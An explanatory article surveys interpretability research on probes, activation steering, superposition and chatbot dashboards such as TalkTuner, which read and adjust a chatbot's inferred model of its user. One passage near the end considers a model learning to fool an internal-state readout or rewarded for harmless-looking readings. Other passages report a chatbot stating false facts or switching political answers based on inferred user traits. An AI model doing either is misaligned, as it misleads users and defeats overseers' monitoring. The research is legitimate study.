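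A truth direction can also be accurate on one dataset but fail on another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements of the same kind, the probes from layers 4 to 10 rated nearly all true statements as false and nearly all false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers did generalize to negated statements. The early layers may represent something like whether the words in a sentence belong together, which matches truth only in statements without negation. ITI chooses heads by their accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA answers, which doesn't distinguish directions that generalize to negated statements from those that don't.

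Steering in general has also proved less dependable than it looked in 2023, according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026). Much of the newer evidence concerns contrastive activation addition, a related method that averages the differences between paired examples with and without a behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the resulting vector works better when the individual differences point in similar directions. When they don't, more inputs are "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector pushes the model the wrong way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), however, tested 50 behaviors and found that the size of the gap between positive and negative examples had almost no value for predicting success.

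As a control, Li and colleagues tested a random direction, which barely changed LLaMA's combined score (31.2%, against 42.3% for the truthful direction under the same protocol), so shifting activations in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to produce the gain. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses a stricter control, a vector built by the same procedure but with randomized signs, to check how much of an effect is due to the labeled concept.

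### Selecting answers instead of steering them

A direction that predicts good answers is useful even if adding it to the model's activations has no effect. In *Q-Probe*, Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) use such a direction to choose among a model's answers without changing its activations. The model writes *k* answers to a prompt, a linear probe gives each a score *Q* based on the activations, and the system picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/β). With β = 0.1 and three answers scoring 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

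Q-Probe needs only a direction that correlates with quality, whereas ITI needs one that the model uses when it writes. However, Q-Probe can only select from answers the model writes on its own, and the model must generate *k* answers for each one returned. In theory, as *k* grows, Q-Probe approaches the best possible trade-off between a high probe score and staying close to the model's original behavior.

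Li and colleagues trained a probe for Code-LLaMA-7B on 464 short programming problems and sampled 48 answers per problem. Success on new problems rose from 29% for a single sample to 46%, compared with 42% for fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised it to 52%. At least one of the 48 answers was correct in 76% of cases, so the probe often failed to pick a correct answer when one was available.

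The probe's training method made a large difference. A probe trained to predict whether each program would pass its tests reached only 38–40%, because it used much of its capacity to learn which problems were hard. The better probe was trained to compare answers to the same problem, as it has to do in use.

### Keeping a chatbot to its instructions

Companies usually set a chatbot's persona or rules in a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long the prompt keeps its effect. Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with its own system prompt, talked to each other for eight rounds. At each round the team swapped in a test question and scored the reply with a short program, for example one that checked whether it was in French as instructed. Across 200 conversations,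 the tested copy gradually stopped following its own prompt and even began to follow its partner's.

Li and colleagues' explanation is attention decay. When a model generates a token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among all earlier tokens. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share π that went to the system prompt stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This shows that attention decay occurs alongside the behavior it is meant to explain, but they present the causal link as a hypothesis.

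Their remedy, split-softmax, changes the attention weights instead of adding a direction. It raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so the total stays 1. If the prompt's share is 0.25 and *k* is 0.5, the new share is 0.5, so every weight on the prompt doubles and every other weight falls by a third.

This reduces the model's general ability somewhat, so the team compared methods at settings that lowered MMLU scores equally. Split-softmax kept the model to its instructions as well as or better than two alternatives. One of them, repeating the system prompt during the conversation, worked better in later turns but used up space in the model's input. The improvement from split-softmax is some evidence for the attention explanation, though extra attention to the prompt could help even if the drift had another cause.

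### Directions that overlap

Steering has side effects when the chosen direction overlaps with others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explained that overlap is likely because of *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, led the work, and Wattenberg was a co-author and core research contributor.

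In the simplest example, a network has to store five features in two numbers. If the features are often active together, the network keeps the two most important, at right angles, and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, as two opposite pairs. If each is absent 90% of the time, it keeps all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. A feature with strength 1 therefore registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbors. On the other two it registers as −0.81, but the network sets negative values to zero. The network can tolerate this interference because few features are active at once. But a researcher who steers by adding 5 along one direction also adds about 1.5 to each neighbor. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far these toy results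 apply to real networks.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering toxic text out of training data, as developers often do, may make toxicity harder to remove from a model's activations. A model that sees little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction shared with unrelated concepts, so removing it would affect those concepts too. In a toy transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature overlapped less with the others as its share of the data grew.

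The team then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, with two training runs for each mixture. Without intervention, models trained on more 4chan text generally produced more toxic output. With ITI applied to 30 heads, toxicity fell as the share rose to 10%, then climbed again, but stayed below that of the steered model trained only on clean text.

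| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |

Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text. On Toxigen, weak steering of the 10% model leaves toxicity lower than strong steering of the clean model does, and it raises the loss much less. On Real Toxicity Prompts the advantage is smaller, and it disappears at a loss of about 2.85. The 10% model was also less toxic after preference training with a method called DPO, scoring 27.45 on Toxigen compared with 38.86 for the clean model. After ordinary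 fine-tuning, its advantage was only slight.

These models are tiny by commercial standards, with about a billion parameters and 20 to 26 billion training tokens. Li and colleagues tell developers to find the right proportion by experiment rather than copy their 10%. The mechanism is also less certain than the effect, because the team measured overlap directly only in the toy transformer. In Olmo-1B, the evidence is that toxicity probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% model than in the clean one.

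### A duck on a capybara

Even a complete list of active features would not show how those features are related. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a scene with a duck and a capybara. If a network represents the scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, the sum is the same whichever animal is sitting on the other. Similarly, if it represents a red cube beside a blue ball by adding vectors for "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball", the sum doesn't indicate which color belongs to which object.

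Networks evidently handle some relations, so they may have ways to bind features together. One proposal is to pass the two vectors through different matrices before adding them, *r* = *Ax* + *By*, where *x* is the animal on top and *y* the one below. Swapping the animals then changes the result. But "duck" now has two directions, one for ducks on top and another for ducks underneath, and a researcher searching for features will find both without knowing that they represent the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features.

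Echoes could explain why the best direction for predicting a behavior is often not the best for changing it. Suppose a layer adds to each token a transformed copy of the previous one. Toxicity in the current word then lies along **v**, and toxicity in the previous word along *A***v**. A probe trained only on the last word of a prompt, which may be a harmless "the", will find *A***v**. If the next word depends more on **v**, subtracting *A***v** will have little effect. Wattenberg and Viégas count ITI among the cases where the two directions differ. In ITI, shifting along the probe's direction gave a combined score of 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for shifting along the difference between averages. They also acknowledge the more ordinary explanation that probes pick up correlations the model doesn't use.

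Other binding schemes could hide information from probes entirely. A network might mark "red" and "cube" as belonging together by giving both the same arbitrary tag, much as a database links records by an ID number. The tag can differ in every sentence and has no meaning of its own, so a probe for a fixed concept would not detect it. Wattenberg and Viégas call such information "dark matter", and they describe their arguments as conjectural. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg later found a shared structure in how Othello-GPT represents the board, with one vector for the square and another for its state. This is a concrete case of binding, though in a very small world.

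*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a long review that Wattenberg co-authored with many others, raises both concerns. It states that its views are not necessarily those of any one co-author. The review leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally right or only useful. It also warns that treating activations as a "bag of features" ignores how the features are arranged, and that this arrangement may be needed to understand why a network treats some features alike.

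Sharkey and colleagues say the success of probes and steering supports a weak claim, that networks represent *some* concepts as directions. They think the strong claim, that networks represent all concepts this way, is false for some models. They would use probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test with interventions and on data unlike the training set. They also want interpretability methods to compete with the alternatives on real tasks. ITI didn't meet that standard when compared with putting examples in the prompt.

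They also question whether steering is the best use of interpretability, since most of machine learning already works on changing what models do. They suggest that interpretability researchers may have more to contribute by reading a model's internals to audit, debug or monitor it in use, which few other fields attempt.

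## Showing users what a chatbot infers about them

In 2023 Fernanda Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a fancy work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman. An English speaker would have missed this because English rarely marks the gender of the person addressed. As Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box*, an article from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Viégas told Wattenberg about the exchange, and they wondered what else the chatbot was inferring.

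The exchange didn't establish that ChatGPT had an internal model of its user. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) point out that any program that captured the statistics of Portuguese well enough would switch forms after the word "dress". They argue that researchers should look for such a model and, if they find one, show it to the user.

### The argument for a dashboard

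The argument begins with the premise that complicated machines need instruments, such as the fuel gauge in a car or the thermometer in an oven. Viégas likes to use steam locomotives as an example. The earliest had controls for starting and stopping but no gauge for water, and some exploded. In a talk reported in Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she said that railways later measured speed, coal and water from special "dynamometer cars", and safety improved.

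Viégas and Wattenberg argue that a display is useful even though users can ask a chatbot about its state, because there may be information the system "cannot or will not express", and because a light or a dial can convey a simple fact faster than a paragraph. The analogy with cars is limited, since a driver can check a fuel gauge by filling the tank but a chatbot user has no easy way to check a truthfulness gauge.

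The next premise is that neural networks contain readable models of their world. In 2023 the evidence came from probes, TCAV and Othello-GPT, and none of it concerned a chatbot's user. Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument "tentative and untested" and said they had found no specific evidence of a user model or a system model in any large system. But they needed only a weak version of the premise, because a display would be useful if a few readable features affected the chatbot's behavior, even if the rest of the network was uninterpretable memorized statistics.

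The last premise is that the user model and the system model are the two most worth displaying, since every conversation has a user and a system. The essay illustrates both with a notorious exchange in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told someone "You have not been a good user" and added "I have been a good Bing." The authors suspected that the first remark came from an internal judgment of the user and the second from a representation of the chatbot itself. They define the system model loosely, so it could include whether the chatbot is writing fact or fiction, or whether it is trying to deceive. They don't mean to imply that the chatbot is conscious.

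This premise is the most speculative. A programmer might care more about the coding style the system has adopted than about its estimate of their age, and Viégas and Wattenberg say that only extensive experiments can settle which features are useful. In 2023 they speculated that the two models would be "universally important", but in *Dashboards for AI* (2025) they wrote "generally important".

They favor plain gauges for such a display, partly because an interface that looks like a machine reminds people that they are using one. A sudden change, such as a switch from fact to fiction, should stand out. Unstable readings are worth showing too. On a Tesla's screen, nearby cars sometimes flicker between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the car's picture of the road is imperfect. Other readings may be accurate but unwelcome, such as a coding assistant's low estimate of a programmer's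 skill.

### Sliders for pathologists

Wattenberg and Viégas had already worked on SMILY, a medical image search system that gives users control over a network's concepts. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*. A pathologist gives SMILY an image of tissue from a biopsy, and it finds similar images from past patients along with their diagnoses. However, the images may not be similar in the way the doctor needs. They may match an irrelevant patch of tissue when the doctor cares about whether the glands have fused.

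SMILY therefore offers sliders for medical concepts, built with the method behind TCAV. The network turns each image into a point **q** in a 128-dimensional space, where "fused glands" has a concept direction **v**. Setting the slider to +0.5 moves the search to

**q**′ = **q** + 0.5**v**,

and SMILY returns the images nearest to the new point. The network itself doesn't change. Pathologists who didn't know which results had used the slider rated the presence of the chosen concept at 5.4 out of 7 with it and 2.6 without. Users could also crop the image or pick out good examples from the results.

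Twelve pathologists then assessed six difficult prostate images each, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary list of similar images. They rated SMILY's results as more useful (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and the system as more capable (6 against 4.7). Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly, though Cai and colleagues note that detecting a subtle difference would take a full clinical trial.

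Some of the pathologists also used the tools to investigate the algorithm itself. When a result surprised them, they removed a feature from the image and searched again to see whether the algorithm had been reacting to it. This helped them tell the algorithm's mistakes from their own. But Cai and colleagues warn that a doctor who keeps adjusting a search until the results agree with an initial hunch may only be confirming a bias.

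The *Mental Models* chapter of the *People + AI Guidebook*, from Google's PAIR group, covers people's understanding of how a product works and how their actions affect it. It advises designers to decide which aspects of an AI system to explain, and to weigh the pros and cons of presenting it as human-like.

### TalkTuner

The 2023 essay left open whether a chatbot has a user model that a display could read. Yida Chen led a project to look for one, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The team used LLaMA2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, because reading activations requires access to the model's internals.

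The team needed conversations labeled with facts about the user, so they had language models write them while playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. Race is not among these four attributes, although Weaver lists it. The team then trained linear probes on the chatbot's activations to predict each label. The data at first included non-binary users, but the team removed the category because the generated conversations conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

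TalkTuner uses two kinds of probe:

- *Reading probes* supply the numbers on the display. The team added the start of a sentence to the conversation, "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probe on the activations at its last word, where the chatbot would be about to state its guess.
- *Control probes* change the chatbot's behavior. The team trained them on activations at the end of the user's own message, just before the chatbot replies.

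To make the chatbot treat someone as, say, upper-class, the system steers it along the control probe's weight vector with an adjustable strength *N*.

The team kept the two kinds of probe separate because those that read an attribute most accurately were not the best at controlling it. Wattenberg and Viégas's echo features, in which one concept has several directions, may explain this.

In the clearest example, a user asks how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii. The chatbot offers direct and indirect flights when the user's inferred socioeconomic status is turned up, but falsely says there are no direct flights when it is turned down. (Harvard Magazine, reporting an early version, has the trip starting in Boston.) The question is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the edited activations. A user who saw only one of the answers would have no reason to suspect that the chatbot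 had changed a fact.

Chen and colleagues also found that the chatbot recommended steadily more expensive New York apartments and cars as they increased *N* for "upper class". These results are good evidence that the control directions affect the answers. They don't show how often ordinary users get such answers, since an edit can push the activations further than a real conversation would.

The dashboard sits to the left of the chat. It lists the four attributes and the probes' confidence in each category, such as child, adolescent, adult or older adult for age, and updates after every turn. According to Weaver, mentioning a transistor radio might be enough for the user to be classified as an "older adult". The user can fix an attribute at a chosen value and have the chatbot answer again.

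### Nineteen users

Chen and colleagues tried TalkTuner with 19 people. The participants used a plain chatbot, one with a read-only dashboard, and one with a dashboard that let them change the attributes. They asked for everyday advice, such as how to plan a trip or dress for a party.

After six turns, the user model was right about participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, and its accuracy had improved as the conversations went on. This is some evidence that probes trained on synthetic conversations work on real ones. It is hard to say how strong the evidence is, because a program that always guessed "adult" would also do well on age in a group made up mostly of adults.

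Eight participants said they were surprised that the user model existed and was so accurate. Seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent. Eleven enjoyed it and wanted to use it again. One said if the chatbot was going to have a user model, a visible and adjustable one was better than a hidden one.

The controls also helped participants find bias. Some noticed that the chatbot gave shorter and less detailed answers when it took the user to be a woman. Discoveries like this often reduced their trust in the chatbot, which is reasonable. Participants also trusted it more when its inferences about them were accurate, which is less justified because a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give that person bad advice.

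Some users were uncomfortable with the idea. One disliked AI "analyzing who I am behind the screen". Another pointed out that a person with little money might not like having to set the control to "low". Chen and colleagues leave open how a dashboard should treat sensitive attributes and whether men and women experience it differently.

### Why Wattenberg wants users to see it

Wattenberg told Weaver that the same system "gives diametrically opposed answers depending solely on who the user is". He called this an effective way to tailor answers "but also a problematic way". Viégas gave an example in her 2023 talk. Researchers asked a chatbot whether it preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a bigger one with more. It chose the smaller one after the user claimed to be a conservative man, and the bigger one after the user claimed to be a liberal woman. A user who sees only one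 of these answers may take it as objective, and a display of the inferred politics would at least give them a reason to doubt it.

Wattenberg also thinks people are wrong to expect AI to be a blank slate. Nobody expects that of another human in a conversation, he said, and people should likewise treat AI as "something that has a point of view". This doesn't commit him to the view that a chatbot has opinions in the human sense. He advises users to take its assumptions into account, as they would a person's.

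Wattenberg's main statement on regulation is his 2025 essay with Viégas. They call speedometers and speed limits "a perfect pairing of instrumentation and regulation", because a limit is only workable if drivers can see how fast they are going. They suggest that dashboards could likewise show which measurements should have standards, and that society will find it hard to agree on safety limits without dashboards. They don't propose any particular limit or law, but they say controls may be especially important for protecting children and other vulnerable users.

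Both essays also consider a model that tries to harm people, without estimating how likely that is. They argue that a readout of the model's internal state would help because it would give people information the model might not have. They ask whether a model could learn to fool the readout or trick a user into revealing what the readout shows, and they suggest a social norm "against telling a robot its own emotions". Such a norm might stop careless disclosure, but it wouldn't help if training had rewarded the model for producing harmless-looking readings.

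### Objections and Zittrain's proposal

Viégas and Wattenberg brought TalkTuner to a Berkman Klein workshop in 2025, where researchers and practitioners objected, among other things, that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. This objection could apply to TalkTuner because language models wrote the conversations used to train its probes. A probe for "older adult" may have learned how a language model caricatures the elderly.

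If the chatbot relies on a stereotype when it replies, users should want to see that stereotype. The steering experiments suggest that it does rely on something like one. But those experiments used the control probes, while the numbers on the display come from the reading probes, so the experiments are only indirect evidence that the chatbot uses what the display shows. The workshop proposed using real conversations as well as synthetic ones.

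Participants also worried that a simple interface can obscure a complicated system. Four attributes are certainly a small part of what a chatbot represents about its user. Chen and colleagues want a more detailed user model, but more detail would make the display harder to read. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest showing a feature only when it changes suddenly, which is one way to limit the clutter.

Others feared that malicious people could use a dashboard to steer a chatbot toward harmful output. Viégas and Wattenberg had anticipated this in 2023, comparing a dashboard to a speedometer, which may tempt some drivers to see how fast the car will go but is still worth having. That comparison assumes the benefits outweigh the risks, and nobody has yet measured either for a chatbot dashboard.

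The commercial objection is harder to answer. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and the Berkman Klein Center's faculty director, gives the example of a car dealership's AI sales assistant. After a friendly conversation, the assistant may have a firm and accurate estimate of how much the buyer is ready to spend, while the buyer has no such insight into the dealer.

In an article for *The Atlantic*, which Weaver quotes, Zittrain proposes that the public "ask or demand" that the companies operating these models share basic information about what the models "believe" about users, and let users correct it. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What AI Thinks It Knows About You* (2025), he also writes that where researchers can measure a model's stereotypes accurately, they can try to insist that it "'believe' something different".

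This would help the car buyer, who could see the inferred budget and lower it. But to show people their inferred income, an operator must first turn a pattern of activations into an explicit label, which it could then store or sell. Zittrain's proposal would therefore work better with limits on what operators may do with the labels.

### Neural transparency

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) at the MIT Media Lab ran a larger test of whether such displays help people. They studied people who design their own chatbots by writing a system prompt. Their display previews the chatbot's personality before the conversation starts, so it is closer to Viégas and Wattenberg's system model than to the user model.

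For each trait, such as empathy or sycophancy, they had a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, answer questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. The difference between the average activations is the trait's direction **b**. If **a** is the vector of activations at the last token of the user's system prompt, the trait's score is

*s* = **a** · **b** / ‖**b**‖,

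the distance that the prompt's activations extend along the trait's direction. The interface rescales the scores and draws them as wedges around a circle.

Eighty people each designed a chatbot for emotional support, predicted its traits, and then talked to it for up to ten minutes. Forty-two of them saw the display after making their predictions. The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

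Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge their chatbots. They may be right, but they compared users' ratings with the display's scores, not with what the chatbots went on to write. The scores also vary in quality. When the team wrote test prompts calling for a trait at five different levels, the requested level explained up to 90% of the variation in the best scores but only 34% in the hallucination score. The team also notes that converting people's coarse ratings to the display's scale may have exaggerated the users' errors.

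People liked the display, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But it didn't lead them to revise their prompts more often, design different personalities, or feel better able to predict unintended behavior. One participant did get a useful warning when the display indicated that the chatbot gave little priority to honesty, although the prompt had asked for it. The chatbot then presented false information.

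Those who saw the display reported more trust in their chatbot at the end of the session, 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 for those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the display increased trust. The change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups, and the difference at the end (p = 0.042) was the only significant result among ten comparisons. If the ten were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time.

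If this display does increase trust, that is an improvement only if the chatbot deserves it, and the display didn't make people feel any better at predicting what their chatbot would do. TalkTuner's users often lost trust after they changed an attribute and saw the answer get worse. Being able to change attributes may therefore matter more than seeing them, though the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

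### From prototype to product

In November 2023, Viégas said of AI dashboards, "Nothing like this exists today." By 2025 she and Wattenberg could point to displays and controls that the company Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce had built for certain features of a chatbot's internal state, though neither explicitly showed a user model. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) still describe tools for examining a model's internals as built for researchers. Their browser tool lets non-experts move activations from one prompt to another, but a test with 61 people did not establish whether it taught them more than an existing tutorial.

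None of these accounts identifies a commercial chatbot that shows people its internal model of them. The closest widely used equivalents are older and simpler, such as Google's "Why This Ad" feature, which gives a general explanation of ad targeting on request. Outsiders could build TalkTuner because Meta had released the model's weights. For a closed model, the operator would have to supply the readings. In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg suggested that companies selling access to a chatbot could send data about its internal state along with the text, and let other developers decide how to display that data.
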